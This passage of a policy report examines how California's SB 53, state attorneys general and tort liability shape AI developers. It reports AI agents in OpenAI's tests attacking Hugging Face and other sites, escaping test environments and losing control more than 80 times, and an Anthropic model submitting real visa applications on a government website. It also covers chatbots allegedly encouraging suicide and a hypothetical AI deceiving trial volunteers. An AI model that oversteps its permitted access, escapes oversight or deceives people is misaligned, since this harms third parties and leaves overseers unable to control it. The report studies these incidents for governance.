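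California's officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". His reading of a badly drafted definition is defensible, but he gave it before METR and Redwood published their findings. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

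To know whether it must report under this definition, a developer also has to establish whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk of catastrophe has risen, but an investigation after the report should answer those questions. Even if a report had been compulsory, it would have contained little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment was, what pressures the agents faced, and how long OpenAI took to detect the attack and warn Hugging Face.

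The voluntary investigation left many such questions open. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

OpenAI did notify the European authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. It also recommends telling developers which data to preserve and testing ways to protect companies that report early and candidly. Without such protection, a company that looks hard for incidents could be worse off than one that doesn't, because it will have more to report.

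Similar incidents occurred at Anthropic and Meta, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a stranger incident, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on the State Department's website and, in May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

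Anthropic reported this to the federal government. The White House then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, so any increase in reporting after October could be due to that statement as easily as to California's law. In late November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that companies still decided how, when and what to report after their agents escaped.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

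On 21 August, a month after admitting responsibility for the attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would require developers to monitor these models for possible serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

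OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that deceived its developer without attacking anyone else, or the visa applications, since the model used a public form. It also wouldn't require a report about a model in training that could help people make biological weapons.

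The request was still a large change from OpenAI's earlier position. A year before, OpenAI (2025) had warned in a letter to Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The company didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, but it later backed the New York and Illinois laws.

OpenAI calls its current approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the basis of a national standard. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, described the idea in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) on 15 July, six days before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. The public admission therefore didn't prompt the general strategy. However, the attack explains the specific request about models in training, which addressed the gap the attack had exposed.

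Calvin welcomed the request on X. He wrote that many policymakers still find it surprising that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI.

OpenAI continued in the same direction on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state bills until Congress acted. OpenAI endorsed four Californian bills the same day, according to Forkast, including one on biological threats. Newsom signed two of the others, on AI auditors and independent verification, that day, so OpenAI's endorsement came too late to help them much.

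### Did the law cause OpenAI to slow down?

OpenAI also changed its training and release plans in August, which would count as level 3 influence if a state had caused it. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to shape a model's behavior, on the models it planned to release next. It put on hold its largest planned reinforcement learning run but continued smaller ones. It also said it was expanding its monitoring and applying safeguards earlier in training, which would count as level 2 changes if an outsider confirmed them.

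According to TechSpot, OpenAI attributed these decisions both to its agents' attacks on Hugging Face and others and to the cyber capability of its new model, Astra. It had already slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its framework.

SB 53 may have strengthened the second reason. Since January, the law had required OpenAI to follow that framework, so ignoring the critical level could have been illegal as well as embarrassing. But OpenAI had created the framework before SB 53 existed, and might have slowed Astra anyway after such a public failure.

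Anthropic's behaviour also suggests the law was not decisive. Within days of OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, as Axios reported. Both companies have the same duties under SB 53. The outcomes differed because of their frameworks, their models and their judgement of the risk, all of which SB 53 leaves to them. OpenAI then said it was rewriting its framework, and the new version will determine what the law requires of it next time.

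Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI had a less flattering reason to pause, since it could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. If the employee is right, OpenAI's pause supports a law that applies to every company, because one that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

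### Newsom's order of September 2026

OpenAI had made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and a month later Newsom was still asking how to close the gap. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It also cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to assess four changes to the law:

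- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' labs to conduct regular audits and evaluations
- having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control, so that it covers the recent cases

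The first two would address the main weakness of SB 53, which is that the state has to trust most of what a company files. An auditor working inside OpenAI in May might have asked about the irregular activity long before the attack on Hugging Face. Under the fourth, a loss of control would count even if no one was killed or injured.

The order asked agencies for advice, told them to publish the application rules for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, and brought forward work on the new law on AI auditors to December 2027. The agencies' November recommendations, which included wider incident reporting, need legislation to take effect. The Governor of California justified the recommendations by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments.

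Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will commit to outside monitoring, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, so the commitment will become enforceable without any new law if the companies write it into those frameworks in firm language. That requirement won't apply if they announce the commitment only in blog posts and speeches.

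### Have whistleblowers used their new protection?

Because whistleblowers' reports are confidential, the public can't easily tell whether any employee has made one. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments limited which employees the California law protects and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

Suppose a developer fired a safety researcher for telling METR, a private organisation, about a serious danger. To be covered by SB 53, the researcher would have to show that their job involved assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, as at least some safety jobs probably do. But SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues. The researcher would therefore have less protection than if they had told the attorney general, even though METR is probably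 better equipped to understand the danger.

### What California still has to decide

Some of SB 53's effect will depend on choices that officials haven't made yet. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists several: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how the state should sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. A strict requirement for detail would have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because OpenAI's defence relied on ambiguous wording.

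The Carnegie report supports SB 53's basic approach and argues that the law is useful mainly because it produces evidence for later rules. By that standard, the law started poorly with the Hugging Face attack, since most of the evidence came from the victim, the developer's voluntary statements and an investigation whose limits the developer had set. Singer and colleagues want California to obtain more information about serious incidents, increase the supply of qualified evaluators and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

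Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome. One writer now works at Anthropic, another, Michael Chen, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project is at OpenAI. These moves are a reason for caution about the report's favourable view of SB 53, but Chen's move also suggests that the office is hiring people who can understand the documents it receives.

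## What can state attorneys general make developers do?

California's emergency office decided that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack anyway, using general laws that long predate frontier AI.

An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer and can sue on the public's behalf without waiting for an injured person to come forward. The office supervises charities, so it has a say over any developer that a charity controls. It also enforces consumer protection law against companies that mislead the state's residents. Attorneys general from several states can act jointly, which makes their demands harder to ignore but gives them no extra legal authority.

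### Why OpenAI had to satisfy two states

Charity supervision has had the clearest effect so far, because OpenAI began as a charity. In December 2024, it proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to end the charity's oversight. A lot of OpenAI's funding depended on the plan. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) in a later lawsuit against the company, half of a $40 billion investment by SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. A state that delayed the plan in court could have put $20 billion at risk, far more than any likely fine under SB 53.

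OpenAI's charity is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the recapitalization plan.

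California also had jurisdiction because the charity operates and holds assets there. The state's agreement with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), cites a charity supervision law that also covers nonprofits formed in other states. California and Delaware could therefore each have gone to court even if the other had consented.

OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control in May 2025, after both offices had pressed it. The offices then negotiated with OpenAI over the replacement plan and agreed in late October not to object to it. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors.

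### What the states won and what OpenAI already had

The agreements give a central role to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the charity's directors. Some of the terms the states announced were already in place.

| Subject | What California's agreement says | New in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a release | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | No, but OpenAI must now warn the state before materially changing the committee's authority |
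| Approving safety decisions | A contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions | The practice existed; the written contract and the state's copy of it are new |
| Priority of the mission | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | New for the company, but the charity already existed to serve that mission |
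| Separate directors | The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, and one more director must serve only the charity within a year | Yes |
| Information | Public reports at least once a year, and quarterly meetings between senior company staff and the attorney general's office | Yes |
| Notice | 21 days' warning before the charity consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a headquarters outside California | Yes |

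The power to stop a release would matter most for safety, but the states can claim little credit for creating it. The agreement says the committee "has and will continue to have" this power under a board decision of 15 September 2024, more than three weeks before Jennings opened the Delaware review. California's inquiry may have begun earlier. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation, which would have begun around April 2024. That investigation could have influenced the board's decision, but Bonta didn't say it did.

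The states achieved a lot compared with OpenAI's first plan, which would have left the charity with no control over safety. Compared with OpenAI's structure in September 2024, they mostly preserved existing powers and added duties to report and give notice, while investors got rid of the profit cap. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charity's mission.

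Some terms are weaker than the announcements suggested. Bonta said OpenAI had committed to remain in California, but the agreement makes this subject to the directors' other legal duties. OpenAI would have to give notice before moving but wouldn't need permission. The charity also keeps control only as long as it holds its special shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

Nearly all of the charity's directors also sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the safety committee needed more independence.

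### How the agreements worked in 2026

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had met no resistance. Its requests for more information had also delayed a release at other times. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging, but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

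Delaying a model is influence at level 3, but it's hard to credit the states with it because the committee already had the power to delay models. At most, the states stopped OpenAI from removing that power in the restructuring. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether either delay came after the agreements.

The committee did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later. The committee could have demanded safeguards, because its remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. But it would have needed to know about the problem, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone had told it. Its members are part-time directors, and the committee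 apparently has no staff of its own.

As of September 2026, OpenAI had not yet appointed a second director to serve only the charity, which it had to do by late October. The two directors it added in July each sat on both boards. It also hadn't published its first annual report. For at least seven other terms, the coalition could only presume that OpenAI was complying, because the relevant contracts and meetings are private. The attorneys general may know more, but the public can't check whether they are enforcing the terms they negotiated.

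### Why Bonta sued under consumer law

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026) that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading and unfair business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community.

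The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, yet tested them in a flawed environment without the safeguards it uses in released products. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. If the allegations are true, those assurances were misleading, and the tests exposed anyone with an internet connection to attack. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

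OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found. It also said it had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

Neither the state's two legal grounds nor the introduction to its complaint mentions the 2025 agreement, even though the charity that signed it is a defendant. Bonta probably chose the case that was easier to prove. The state would need evidence of what directors considered in private to show that they had put revenue ahead of the mission, whereas OpenAI's statements about its testing are public. The state can still use the agreement, because it reserves the attorney general's other rights and sends disputes to the same San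 Francisco court.

The agreement also entitled the state to regular meetings and timely information. A year later, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that description is fair, the agreement failed to secure timely information when the state most needed it.

The investigation did get OpenAI to tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Obtaining this information is influence at level 1. The lawsuit is too recent to have changed how OpenAI tests models, and the improvements that OpenAI cites came before it.

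Consumer law can also cover promises that SB 53 doesn't. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with SB 53. Not For Private Gain says the new framework omits the older one's promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. If so, OpenAI could break that promise without violating its duty under SB 53 to follow the new framework. The law would also have given OpenAI less reason to slow its Astra model than the older framework suggests. An attorney general could still argue that OpenAI misled the public by advertising a promise it didn't keep.

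### Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT

Florida had sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack, over harm to ChatGPT users. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put growth ahead of safety and misled families about the risks. The complaint says that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data without parental oversight.

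Florida's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). The state wants damages, a court order against the practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

These penalties could be much larger than SB 53's, depending on how the court counts violations. The complaint alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If the court counted one violation for each of 20,000 of those children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Under SB 53, a skipped test might count as a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, however many people use the model.

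Florida bases its authority over OpenAI on the product's millions of users in the state, not on where the company is incorporated or has its offices. The state also says it is making no claims under federal law, which should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. The case appears to be still pending, with no public ruling on whether the claims succeed. The Associated Press reported that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

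A win for Florida might force OpenAI to change its age checks, its advertising or how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. It would do less about weapons or loss of control, although a large penalty for ignoring safety warnings could make developers take other warnings more seriously.

### The letter from fifteen states

On 3 August 2026, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack. All were Republicans, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, so the pressure on OpenAI didn't come only from Democratic states such as California. The letter, published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), made three demands:

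- preserve all records of the attack, earlier intrusions and staff concerns about testing
- protect employees who report unlawful or harmful activity from retaliation
- stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking, until OpenAI can show that it runs them safely

The demand to preserve records has the most legal force, because a court can punish a company for destroying evidence it knows may be needed in a lawsuit. The states would need a court order to make OpenAI stop testing. A long halt could harm safety, since developers use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it.

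OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the letter publicly. The letter may have added to the pressure on OpenAI to pause training, which it did two weeks later, but the company gave other reasons. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

### Limits on these powers

Few developers are open to the kind of pressure that produced the 2025 agreements. No charity controls Google, Meta, Anthropic or xAI, so attorneys general cannot use their authority over charities to demand a role in these companies' safety decisions.

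Attorneys general also choose which cases to bring. Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025 because it didn't see how the case served the state's public interest (Mathew, 2025, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*). More than 60 Californian nonprofits wanted the state to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity, citing Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, as a precedent, but Bonta negotiated instead. A successor could settle the current lawsuit on lenient terms or drop it.

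Companies can reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did, but this wouldn't free OpenAI from every state's authority. California would keep its authority over OpenAI's charity as long as the charity operated or held assets there. Reincorporation also doesn't protect a company from consumer law in states where it still has customers.

### What a small government could copy

Singapore or a Canadian province could bring a case like Florida's, since both can make rules for companies that sell to their residents. Collecting a large penalty would be harder if the developer had few local assets. If the penalty were set per affected user, the total would also be smaller in a small country, and the developer could leave if the court demanded costly changes.

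Scotland can make charity law but not consumer protection law, and consumer protection law is more useful against most developers. Scottish charity law would give Scotland a say over a frontier developer only if the developer's controlling charity operated or held assets there. A small country that persuaded a new AI nonprofit to set up there could write safety duties into the nonprofit's founding documents, when it had less money and less reason to resist than it would later.

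Any government can write to a developer and demand that it preserve records, but the demand has little force unless the government could plausibly sue. Foreign officials can still use information that comes out in American cases. For example, a regulator in Singapore can now ask OpenAI about the 80 losses of control without having needed a subpoena to learn of them.

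## Does the threat of being sued make developers more careful?

Injured people can also sue a developer without waiting for an attorney general to act. By late 2026, many families who blamed chatbots for a death had done so. A developer that expects to lose such cases has a financial reason to prevent the harm.

### How paying for harm should prevent it

A developer that releases a risky model keeps the profits while other people bear much of the risk. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and liability law can shift that cost back to the developer. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $300 million injury from 2% to 1%. If the developer would have to pay for the injury, the safeguard lowers its expected liability by $3 million, so it installs the safeguard. It should keep adding safeguards until the next one costs more than the expected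 harm it would prevent.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability suits AI better than detailed regulation. Regulators have to know which precautions work before they can require them. Liability leaves finding those precautions to developers, who know their own models best and save money whenever they find a better method.

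How well the threat of a lawsuit works depends on what the injured person has to prove. Under negligence law, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count as one, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are dynamite and a pet tiger, whose owner pays for injuries however careful he was. Product liability covers injuries from defective products, including those with an unsafe design or a missing warning. It is called strict liability, but a dispute about design often depends on whether a safer one was feasible, which is close to asking whether the company was careless.

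In the United States these rules are mostly state law, which federal courts generally apply too. A state's judges could decide that training a powerful, unpredictable model is "abnormally dangerous", like blasting. Weil would prefer that legislatures make that decision, because judges can't announce a rule until a case reaches them, and developers can't respond to a rule they don't know about.

Canadian provinces have similar freedom. Scotland has it for negligence but not for product liability, which many of the American chatbot cases rely on. People outside the United States sometimes sue in American courts. A Canadian mother who blamed ChatGPT for her daughter's suicide sued in a Californian state court, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. It would be easier for her to collect from OpenAI there, but the court may apply Californian law to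 decide what the company owes her family.

### Why liability deters a catastrophe less than an ordinary injury

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, so no court can make it pay more than that. It faces two risks, and for each it could buy a safeguard that removes the risk completely. The numbers are invented.

| | Ordinary injury | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
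| Chance of it happening | 10% | 1% |
| Expected harm to other people | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Most the developer could pay | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Developer's expected payment | $100 million | $500 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $40 million | $2 billion |
| Does the developer buy it? | Yes | No |

The second safeguard is a much better bargain than the first for everyone else, because it prevents $10 billion of expected harm for $2 billion. But it saves the developer only $500 million. Bankruptcy limits what the developer can lose, so it ignores 95 cents of every dollar of catastrophic harm.

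Stricter liability wouldn't fix this, since the table is already based on victims winning every time. A richer defendant would help because it has more to lose from a disaster. Google's parent company, for example, is worth trillions of dollars, far more than a startup with an equally dangerous model. But after the worst disasters, there might be no working courts in which to sue.

### Charging developers for near misses

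Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, when a model causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so the court adds that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim.

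In the example above, the developer avoids paying for $9.5 billion of expected harm. Suppose a court would charge it that amount after a near miss, and that the $2 billion safeguard would prevent near misses as well as catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss is 50%, the developer's expected payments rise by $4.75 billion and it buys the safeguard. If the chance is 10%, they rise by only $950 million, to $1.45 billion, which is less than the safeguard costs. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly when developers expect few near misses. He also accepts that a developer might learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the larger danger, and would have courts base the damages on how closely the two are connected.

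Existing law is far from this. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The punitive damages in his example are also 200 times the victims' losses. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would satisfy the Constitution, so a state legislature might not be able to authorise such a sum. Scottish courts don't award punitive damages at all.

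If the jury had chosen 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the bill would have fallen from $2 billion to $200 million, and no one can reliably say which figure is right. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury can at least see how the system failed. That is true, but a regulator can require better security after deciding only that the risk is serious, while a jury would have to put a number on it.

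Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough capital to cover itself, couldn't release the model. This would give insurers, as cautious outsiders, a say over releases, which no state law now does. But no insurer could cover $1 trillion, so legislators would have to require less cover, and the developer would have little reason to worry about harm above that amount.

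Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulators take over. They worry that case law develops too slowly and that a reckless developer may ignore the risk of being sued. They suggest the nuclear industry as a model. A 1957 law limits nuclear operators' liability and requires them to insure up to that limit. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe.

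### What courts have decided about chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech, and that product liability didn't apply because the app was a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case continue. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she treated the app as a product as long as the defect lay in its design and not in the ideas it expressed. She was also "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, draws attention to that qualifier.

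In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free speech group FIRE calls the judge's analysis cursory and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. No appeals court decided who was right, because Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms.

OpenAI faces the same arguments in more cases. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. OpenAI denies responsibility. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases about psychological harm from ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In its filings there, OpenAI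 calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". Another National Law Review article goes too far in saying this description would decide the matter if the court accepted it, because plaintiffs in such cases usually also claim negligence, which doesn't require a product.

A Delaware case suggests that developers could lose lawsuits even if chatbot output counts as speech. In July 2026, a state judge let an activist sue Google for defamation over false accusations made by its Bard chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). Defamation law deals with harmful speech, so Google can't avoid liability just by showing that Bard's output was speech.

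Plaintiffs keep filing lawsuits. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted five private suits against OpenAI in about a week of October. But no case over a chatbot death appears to have reached a verdict, so developers still have to guess what losing one would cost.

### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Both companies changed their products anyway. On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced new protections for minors, and it later gave them a separate, more restricted model. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, giving up part of the audience for its main product.

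On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT wouldn't work, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

Government officials were also pressing the companies. Forty-four attorneys general warned AI companies about child safety the day before the Raines sued, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry that September. In October, Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported. Character.AI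 announced its ban on minors about two weeks later.

The same-day announcements are good evidence that the lawsuits affected the timing. It's less clear that the companies feared having to pay damages. A complaint in a case like Raine's makes a child's conversations with the chatbot public, and a company might respond to that publicity even if it expected to win in court.

Judges can also give developers direct orders. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her alleged stalker off ChatGPT. The judge granted the request in less than one business day, according to the woman's lawyer in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order mainly prevented the company from restoring it.

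### A defendant that may be unable to pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs before potential litigation liabilities. The company owed more than $50 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* attributes its failure to development costs. The lawsuits probably contributed but don't seem to have been the main cause.

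Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, and Character.AI said it would keep operating while it looked for a buyer, CBS News reported. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with injury claims then share what is left with its other unsecured creditors. If $30 million remained to cover $100 million of injury claims and $50 million of other unsecured debts, each creditor would get 20 cents for every dollar owed.

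Once a company is close to that point, another claim costs its owners almost nothing, so the threat of one no longer makes them careful. In the table above, it took a trillion-dollar disaster to have this effect on a frontier developer, but a few ordinary injury cases can be enough for a small company. Compulsory insurance would work better for companies like Character.AI, since insurers can cover losses of that size. Victims may also have a richer defendant to pursue. Futurism reported that Conway had allowed Garcia to sue Google and Character.AI's founders as well.

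### State bills to widen or limit liability

Rhode Island legislators have gone furthest towards strict liability. The General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) would make a developer liable if its model injured a non-user through conduct that would be negligent, wrongful or criminal if a person did it. The bill would apply only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. Its size thresholds are much the same as those in SB 1047.

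Under the bill, a developer could have defended itself by showing that its model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. If a model acting as a nurse made a mistake that a competent nurse might make, the developer would have owed nothing. The bill would have made developers liable for their models roughly as employers are liable for their staff. This is milder than the rule for dynamite, whose users are liable for the harm it causes even if they were careful.

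The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) objected that a developer knows little about how other companies use its model and has little control over it. Gilrein (2026), of the trade group TechNet, argued that liability regardless of care would remove the incentive to invest in safety. The opposite is true, because a developer that pays for every injury saves money by preventing one. The coalition's objection is stronger, but a developer that can't foresee how its model will behave in other people's products is arguably the one that should insure against the resulting harm.

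Neither house passed the 2025 bill. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that a House bill to let people injured by AI sue also failed in 2026, while a law requiring companion chatbots to have suicide protocols passed. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced a similar strict liability bill, the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (New York State Assembly, 2025), which went to committee and appears to have stayed there.

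These bills would have given a small state unusual leverage. Rhode Island has only about 1.1 million people, but its bill would have protected people who weren't using the model. If an AI agent broke into a Rhode Island hospital's computers, the hospital could have sued the agent's developer, even one with no customers in the state. The hospital would still have had to show that Rhode Island's courts had jurisdiction over the developer. If it won, California courts would have had to enforce the judgment, whereas a Scottish or Singaporean hospital would first have to ask an American court to recognise a judgment from its home courts.

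Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which OpenAI backed, would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer that had published both documents but was careless could have owed compensation if its model helped someone kill 99 people with a chemical weapon, but not if the attack killed 100. Developers already have less incentive to prevent disasters on that scale because bankruptcy limits how much they would pay, and the bill would have removed most of the remaining incentive.

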